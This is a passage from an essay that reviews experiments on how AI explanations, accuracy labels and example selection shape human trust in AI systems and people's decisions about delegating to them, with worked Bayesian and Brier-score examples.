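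*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper by Lane and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that both kinds of AI help led to better screening decisions than people made alone, but that rationales gave no further improvement. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) quotes the newest version of the research as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales, because screeners who read the rationales wrongly rejected too many entries.

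"Wrongly" means that a separate panel of experts would have let the entry through. Nobody yet knows which ventures would have succeeded, so the experiment can't show whether the screeners or the panel judged better. It also measured only whether screeners agreed with each recommendation. No screener learned that GPT-4 had been right about one entry and then decided whether to rely on it for another.

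Other experiments with written explanations also found that people relied on the AI more without making more accurate decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied somewhat more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them, but their decisions were about as accurate as with the predictions alone, however persuasive the explanation was. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a study from 2021, before the current language models, in which researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft found that explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

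The evidence that explanations make people worse at catching errors is less solid. Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues reported in 2026 that people caught 16.2 percent of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5 percent when it gave only a number for how likely it was to be right. But SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) points out that in a revised version of the paper, the differences between the four kinds of help tested narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also dropped the word "persuasion" from the paper and concluded that no kind of help works best for every task.

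### Explanations that people can check

SmarterArticles concludes that explanations help or hurt depending on whether readers can check them. Anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall, but a written argument that a venture is unoriginal is hard to check without doing the screening again. Screeners at MIT Solve could compare a factual claim with the application, which may be why the rationales had no extra influence when the grounds were objective.

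Checking also has to be worth the effort. In the earlier example, where a check was as bad as losing 5 points of accuracy, the user should have checked unless the AI was right more than 92 percent of the time. If a clear explanation makes checking only as bad as losing 1 point, she should check unless the AI is right more than 98 percent of the time, and she will catch mistakes she would otherwise have missed. An explanation saves her no effort if reading it takes as long as solving the problem.

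Helena Vasconcelos, Ranjay Krishna and colleagues make this argument about people's reliance on AI in general. Many earlier studies had found that explanations don't stop people from accepting wrong answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, the team showed that changing how much mental effort an explanation takes, or how much people gain from engaging with it, could reduce such mistakes. On this view, people who ignore explanations may have judged, sometimes rightly, that reading them would take more effort than it was worth.

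Knowledge of the subject matters too, because a reader needs something to check the explanation against. Ahn and colleagues cite a study by Wang and Yin that tested four kinds of explanation. None of the four helped participants who knew little about the subject to trust the AI more appropriately, while two helped those who knew more, though only a little. Knowledge isn't always enough, since the medical students who were competent but unsure were easily persuaded to give up correct answers.

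Mouse movements from the MIT Solve experiment may show how screeners checked GPT-4's recommendations. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had seen a rationale. They may have found errors by looking more closely. But no one was assigned to look closely, so the screeners may have clicked more because they already disagreed and wanted reasons.

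### Delegating a case the AI has not answered

None of the experiments with written explanations asked people to hand over a new case to the AI. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, the estate agents and finance professionals could do so. Before deciding, some of them had studied charts of how the AI used each piece of information, such as how the predicted price of a flat changed with its size. They didn't get explanations for the cases they were deciding about.

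The charts made people delegate more. Among the 149 estate agents, the share of cases delegated rose from 41 to 54 percent, and among the 200 finance professionals it rose from 53.5 to 59.1 percent.

There is only weak evidence that people thought more highly of the AI once they understood it. The estate agents who saw the charts expected the AI to be right 69 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the finance professionals, the figures were 69 percent with the charts and 70 percent without.

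The charts changed estate agents' confidence in themselves more than their confidence in the AI. Agents who saw the charts expected to price 44 percent of flats correctly, and those who didn't expected 54 percent. Both groups were far too optimistic, since they managed only 14 and 11 percent. Agents expected the AI to beat them by about 10 points without the charts and 25 points with them, and most of that difference came from lower self-confidence.

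The drop in confidence appeared only when the AI's way of predicting differed from a participant's own. An estate agent who sees that the AI gives a lot of weight to something she ignores may start to doubt her own method. It is uncertain how much of the extra delegation this accounts for. In the researchers' analysis, better-calibrated self-confidence explained about a quarter of the effect among estate agents but all of it among finance professionals.

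Delegating more reduced the average pricing error from about €335,000 to €184,000. Much of this drop was bound to happen, because the AI's average error was only about €114,000. The agents would have done even better by delegating everything. Showing that the charts helped people choose *which* cases to delegate would require a further comparison.

For the loan predictions, an earlier test had shown which loans people tend to judge well and which they tend to get wrong. The charts lowered confidence from 67.5 to 61.0 percent for the loans people find hard, and from 69.8 to 66.2 percent for the easier ones. The explanations did separate cases, as useful explanations should, but by how well the *person* would do. The separation was also small, since the difference in confidence between the two kinds of loan grew only from about 2 points to 5, while the difference in people's actual accuracy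 was 34 points.

When the AI's method differs from hers, the estate agent learns that at least one of the methods is probably flawed, but not which one. She couldn't check either method against results, because the example predictions she saw came without the true prices. In these experiments the AI was the better forecaster, so she was usually right to doubt herself. If the AI had learned a false pattern, the same charts could have led her to delegate to a worse forecaster.

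A success would have given her some of the missing evidence. If she had seen the AI correctly price a flat that she would have got badly wrong, she would have had reason to blame her own method for the difference. She could then have used the explanation to work out which other flats the lesson applied to. No experiment described here varied both the explanation and a single success before people were asked to delegate, so we don't yet know how well people combine the two.

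### When people want to know why

An explanation can't help people who don't read it, and people seem least inclined to read one when the AI has done what they expected. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final choice. Some got no explanation, and others saw the important facts highlighted in a table, shown in a bar chart or described in a text. Participants didn't learn during the task whether any answer was correct, so the AI could do what they expected only by agreeing with their first choice.

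When the AI agreed with people's first choice, they spent about half as long on their final one. The time fell by a similar proportion for people who had no explanation to read, and anyone whose choice has just been supported has less to think about, so the drop doesn't prove that people lost interest in the explanation.

Better evidence came from a test of attention. The researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations telling participants to pick the wrong answer, and 87 percent of those who saw that explanation did not follow it. In all of these cases, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice. The researchers admit that they hid the instruction too well. This was also the easiest case, so people may read more carefully when they are less sure.

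Skipping the explanation after an agreement makes sense for the current case. In the earlier example of independent errors, the radiologist and the system were right 84 percent of the time when they agreed, and each was right half the time when they disagreed. An explanation that always revealed the right answer would therefore raise accuracy by 16 percentage points after an agreement and by 50 after a disagreement.

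Seeking an explanation only after a surprising result makes less sense when a radiologist needs to predict how the system will do on the next case. When the system finds a tumour that she also found, she is as unsure as before whether it responds to the lesion or to a marker on the scan. If she will soon use it at another hospital, she has as much reason to want an explanation after an expected success as after a surprising one. If she reads explanations only when she disagrees with the system, she will also learn mostly about scans on which one of them was wrong.

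People sometimes avoid an AI's explanations because they would rather not know how it reached its answer. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and could use an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers, participants more often overruled its most profitable recommendation. But participants whose bonus depended on repayment sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They did this less when the explanations covered only finances or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden. A lender in this position may welcome an unexplained success because it lets her keep delegating without learning how the AI achieved it.

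Chan also found that people undervalued explanations they had no such reason to avoid. In a second experiment, participants had private information, and an explanation would have helped them combine it with the AI's prediction and decide more accurately. They undervalued the explanation because they failed to think through what they would do in each situation it might reveal.

The radiologist could easily make the same mistake. She expects to be right 75 percent of the time at the new hospital and the system to be right 70 percent of the time, so she plans to read the scans herself and sees no use for an explanation. To see the explanation's value, she has to imagine learning from it that the system responds to the lesion, notice that she would then let the system read the scans, and compare its 90 percent accuracy in that case with her own 75 percent.

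## Designing explanations for the errors people make

People often don't look for the explanation that would help them most, so the designer of an AI system has to decide what to show them. Someone whose trust barely changes after the AI succeeds needs different information from someone who then trusts it in the wrong cases.

| Error | What to show | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations move too little | The number of verified results, right and wrong | A recommendation, plus tests of stated accuracy rates |
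| Results on one task affect expectations about an unrelated one | Accuracy for each task, and where a success does not apply | Tests with different kinds of case within one task |
| People expect the AI to find hard what they find hard | Failures on easy cases and successes on hard ones | Tests of teaching examples and saliency maps |
| Expectations start near 100 percent | Typical failures, early on | A recommendation, plus indirect evidence |

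### Counts and accuracy rates

Biswas and colleagues suggest that an AI system display a running record, such as eight verified answers out of ten, and make clear how few examples the user has seen. Suppose someone starts with an estimate of 50 percent and gives it the weight of two observations. After eight successes in ten, she should expect 75 percent, but if she moves only half as far at each step, she will end up between 62 and 63 percent. With the record displayed, she wouldn't have to remember the results and could see that her estimate was low.

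The number of cases matters as much as the success rate. An AI with one success in one attempt and an AI with twenty in twenty are both "100 percent accurate", but a user should expect 67 percent accuracy from the first and 95 percent from the second. Showing only the percentage could make things worse for people who already read too much into a first success.

Biswas and colleagues did not test these displays, but other researchers have tested the simpler measure of telling people how accurate an AI is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave 545 people transcripts of an old American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed which contestant was honest in each of five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five,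 depending on the group, and the researchers told about half the participants its score.

Participants who didn't know the AI's score switched to its answer on 22 percent of transcripts when it was the worst AI, 24 percent when it was the middle one and 25 percent when it was the best. Among those who knew the score, the figures were 14, 17 and 23 percent. The worst AI lowered people's accuracy by 5 percentage points when they didn't know its score and made almost no difference when they did. The best AI raised accuracy by about 10 points either way. People expected every AI to get about three in five answers right, so they learned something new from the score only for the two weaker ones.

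That score had an advantage over real labels because it described the same five transcripts people were judging. A hospital can report only how a system did on earlier scans. The experiment also measured whether people followed advice they could see, rather than whether they delegated.

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied delegation with less reliable accuracy labels. Its 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews. For each one, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AIs without first seeing its output. Good AIs were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Some participants saw an accuracy label for each AI, but a third of the bad AIs had labels as high as those of the good ones, as can happen when a system does well on a standard test but badly on real cases.

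The labels changed which AI people chose, but not how often they delegated. When three of the ten AIs were bad, the share of delegated decisions that went to a bad one fell from 32.1 to 5.5 percent. With six bad AIs it fell from 56.6 to 34.6 percent, and with nine it fell from 92.2 to 84.5 percent.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the labels less well when bad AIs were common, and put the share of bad choices at 15 points too high with six bad AIs and 55 points too high with nine. Those gaps imply targets of about 20 and 30 percent, which are the shares of all ten AIs that were bad but had a high label. A person who sensibly ignores every AI with a low label has four good and two bad ones left in the first case, and one good and three bad ones in the second. If she then chooses at random, 33 and 75 percent of her choices will be bad. Participants were close to the first figure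 and about 10 points above the second, so most of the problem lay in the labels. (With three bad AIs they did better than random choice among the high labels would predict, for no obvious reason.)

Another 30 participants faced nine bad AIs and one good one, which they could identify from a second label showing the quality of each AI's training data. They still delegated only 57.7 percent of decisions, and the resulting loss was equivalent to about five right answers in 30. More information about the AI can't solve that problem if people are overconfident or want to keep control. A record of their own results might help with the overconfidence.

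Biswas and colleagues also recommend that an AI give a calibrated assessment of its own reliability. Designers can't simply ask a language model for one, because Moore found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) that the models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average.

### Where a success stops applying

People can't tell from an overall rate which tasks an AI is good at. Biswas and colleagues therefore recommend showing reliability separately for each task, so that an AI's good grammar doesn't lead people to expect better travel plans from it. The closest tests of this recommendation involve different kinds of cases within one task.

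*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) describes an experiment in which 225 people labeled satellite images, birds or possibly fake hotel reviews. Some worked alone, and the others had help from an AI they were told was 90 percent accurate. The AI was right on 95 percent of ordinary cases, but on only 40 percent of one special group of cases and 20 percent of another. One such group was two similar kinds of woodpecker. On cases in these groups, half of the people with the AI saw a warning that stated the AI's accuracy for that group.

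People who saw the warnings were more accurate than people without any AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, which people labelled well on their own. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who had the AI with warnings and people who had it without, so the warnings account for only part of the improvement. They helped most clearly on the woodpeckers, where people did worse if they saw the AI's answers without a warning. People with warnings also seem to have relied more on the AI when no warning appeared, which makes sense because the absence of a warning suggests that the AI's answer is right.

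Accurate information about an AI's errors isn't always enough to help people correct them. In the hotel review task, participants had to say whether each review was real or fake. When the AI was right on only 20 percent of a certain kind of review, choosing the opposite answer would have been right 80 percent of the time. Yet people who were warned about the AI's low accuracy did no better on those reviews than people who weren't. A designer may need to tell people what to do, for instance by recommending the opposite answer.

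In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues taught new users rules for when to use an AI and when to ignore it. Their software searched past decisions for groups of cases in which people had relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. The new users then learned the rules from examples.

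The main task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. People got 78.5 percent right alone and 77.2 percent with the AI, which was right 79 percent of the time on its own. After the lesson, people with the AI got 82.6 percent right. A shorter lesson that used another method of finding the groups produced 80.4 percent, too close to tell apart from either result. Some of the gain may have come from practice rather than the particular rules.

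The lesson didn't help people answer exam questions with GPT-3.5, an older language model that gave a reason for each answer. They got about 75 percent right with or without the lesson. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lesson had little to add because the AI was much better than people at these questions and its explanations often expressed uncertainty. In both tasks, everyone had already seen a card showing the accuracy of people and of the AI, so the experiments tested what the rules add to that information.

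### Examples that break the human pattern

Making an AI seem less human, as in the black-box experiment, may reduce human projection, but it doesn't tell people what the AI finds hard. Showing them an easy case it got wrong or a hard case it got right would tell them more. *Bayesian Teaching* is a method for choosing such examples. It starts from a conclusion the teacher wants a learner to reach and a model of how the learner reasons, and favours examples that would lead this learner to that conclusion:

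P(examples | conclusion) ∝ P(learner reaches the conclusion | examples) × P(examples)

The last term is the teacher's initial preference among examples, perhaps for short lists over long ones.

Suppose the radiologist's system responds to the marker, and its maker wants her to know this before she moves to the new hospital. She thinks the system is equally likely to respond to the lesion or the marker. Seeing a success at her present hospital would not change that belief, so the method would select failures at a hospital without the marker. A failure there has a 10 percent chance if the system responds to the lesion and a 50 percent chance if it responds to the marker. Seeing one should make her 83 percent sure that the system responds to the marker, and lower the accuracy she expects at the new hospital from 70 to 57 percent. A second failure would lower it to about 52 percent, close to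 the true rate of 50.

The calculation assumes she takes the failures as ordinary results that nobody selected. A dishonest maker could use the same method to choose successes that make the AI look better than it is. The choice of examples also depends on the model of the learner. *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that every method of explaining AI contains such a model, stated or not, and that researchers should state theirs and test it.

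*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on people who had to guess which of two labels an AI had given an image. One group saw only the images. Another also saw saliency maps and four example images, which the researchers chose using a modified copy of the AI as the model of the learner. These explanations raised correct guesses from 49.8 to 55.0 percent. People who saw them predicted more of the AI's mistakes (44.0 percent, compared with 32.5 percent) but fewer of its correct answers (78.9 percent, compared with 85.3 percent).

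The overall gain depends on the researchers' choice of images, on which the AI was wrong twice as often as it was right. If the same rates held for an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, people would predict 80 percent of its answers correctly without help and only 75 percent with it. The help would raise that percentage only for an AI that is right less than about 64 percent of the time. It may still be worthwhile where missing a mistake does far more harm than doubting a correct answer.

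Well-chosen examples helped people predict the AI's correct answers but did not clearly help them predict its mistakes. The maps helped people predict mistakes, especially on images that people found easy, so they did more to counter people's tendency to project their own judgments onto the AI.

In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of help on seven trainee radiologists and a medical student, using an AI that looks for collapsed lungs in X-rays. On average, the participants predicted six of the AI's eight answers correctly. Nobody made predictions without help, so we can't tell whether the help improved them. The maps also gave away much of the answer, because they showed the probability the AI assigned to a collapsed lung at each point, and the AI based its answer on those probabilities.

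In a later part of the experiment, participants saw the AI's answer and decided whether to certify the AI for similar images, which is close to the radiologist's decision about her second scan. They certified it more often when its answer was right. But they could compare the answer with their own reading of the X-ray, so this result doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

For people who start out nearly certain of success, Biswas and colleagues recommend representative demonstrations or practice examples, which let people see failures before one harms anyone. Someone who expects 95 percent success, with a prior strength of ten, should come down to 87.5 percent after ten practice cases with two failures. The examples have to show successes and failures in their true proportion. If the same person saw only five failures, and didn't know that somebody had picked them, their estimate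 would drop to 63 percent however good the AI was.

The original experiments on algorithm aversion give indirect evidence for showing people an AI's failures, since participants who saw a model's results had more realistic expectations of it. But many of them then chose a worse forecaster, often themselves, so people who see the AI's failures should also see their own.

### Scoring an explanation

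An explanation of one success should help people predict the next case. The direct test outlined at the beginning could show whether it does, because everyone sees the same result but only some people see an explanation. Participants would make estimates for several new cases. These would have the same mix of successes and failures that users will encounter, since the image experiment shows how much the mix can matter.

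The *Brier score* measures how good such estimates are. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 75 percent scores 0.25², or 0.0625, if the AI is right and 0.75², or 0.5625, if it is wrong.

Suppose three radiologists have seen the same results and now make estimates for four new scans. The system gets the first three right and the fourth wrong. The first radiologist has no explanation, the second has learned that the system struggles with scans like the fourth, and the third has read a persuasive explanation that omits where the system fails.

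| What she saw | Her four estimates | Average | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Results and a useful explanation | 90%, 90%, 90%, 30% | 75% | 0.030 |
| Results and a persuasive story | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0.228 |

The useful explanation greatly improves the score without changing the average, while the story raises the average by 20 points and worsens the score. If each radiologist reads 80 percent of such scans correctly on her own and delegates a scan when she thinks the system is more likely to get it right, the first radiologist keeps all four scans and can expect 3.2 right answers. The second delegates three and can expect 3.8, and the third delegates all four and gets 3.

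Researchers can also pay people according to this score, because people do best by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 75 percent can expect to score 0.188 if she says so and a worse 0.25 if she says 100 percent. Bhattacharya and colleagues paid people in nearly this way for stating how confident they were in their own guesses. They also found that asking people beforehand to estimate the AI's accuracy changed how often those people later switched to the weakest AI's answers. Both groups in a test should therefore answer the same questions.

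A rise in average trust doesn't show whether an explanation helps people reject wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult questions with help from a fictional language model. Explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether they were right or wrong. Links to sources raised reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they lowered reliance on wrong ones. A designer who looked only at average reliance would choose the explanations and miss the advantage of the links. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, although the researchers didn't assign those contradictions at random.

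An explanation can also help people without changing their trust in the AI. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, the warnings helped people with the woodpeckers but did not significantly change how much they said they trusted the AI.

### Whether a longer record would be enough

A critic could say that people don't need explanations, only more results. If the radiologist's prior counts as much as ten scans, it will make up less than 5 percent of her estimate after 200 verified scans, and knowing how the system works will hardly help her predict its overall success on scans of that kind. In the lie-detection experiment, an accuracy score without any reasons was enough to stop people from losing out by following a bad AI.

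The objection holds when people can check results quickly and easily, the new cases are like the old ones, and the system stays the same. In that case, designers should show the system's record and offer explanations only to people who want them for other purposes, such as finding a fault.

Often the record is too short to show how accurate a system is. If a system is right 80 percent of the time, its observed rate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points after ten cases and by 4 after 100. A hospital may need years to see 100 patients with a rare disease. Cabrera and colleagues point out that software updates can also make the old record a poor guide.

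Building a longer record can also take time and put patients at risk. The radiologist needs a biopsy or a later diagnosis to check each result, and if she delegates scans to the system before she knows how reliable it is, its mistakes can harm patients. She can avoid that risk by reading the scans herself while the system runs alongside, but then it saves her no time until the record is long enough to judge it by.

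Even a long record can come from the wrong cases, as it does at the hospital that uses the marker. The bad AIs with high accuracy labels had the same problem. An explanation can help, but so can a few results from the new hospital. If the system got nine of its first ten scans right there, the radiologist could be about 98 percent sure that it responded to the lesion. If she can collect those ten results within weeks, doing so may be better than relying on an explanation that could be wrong.

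The case for an explanation is stronger when results take years, as with a long-term loan, or when someone has to decide about the first scan. But the explanation has to describe what the system actually responded to. Kim and colleagues note that a language model's explanation usually gives reasons why an answer is correct, which may not be how the model reached it.
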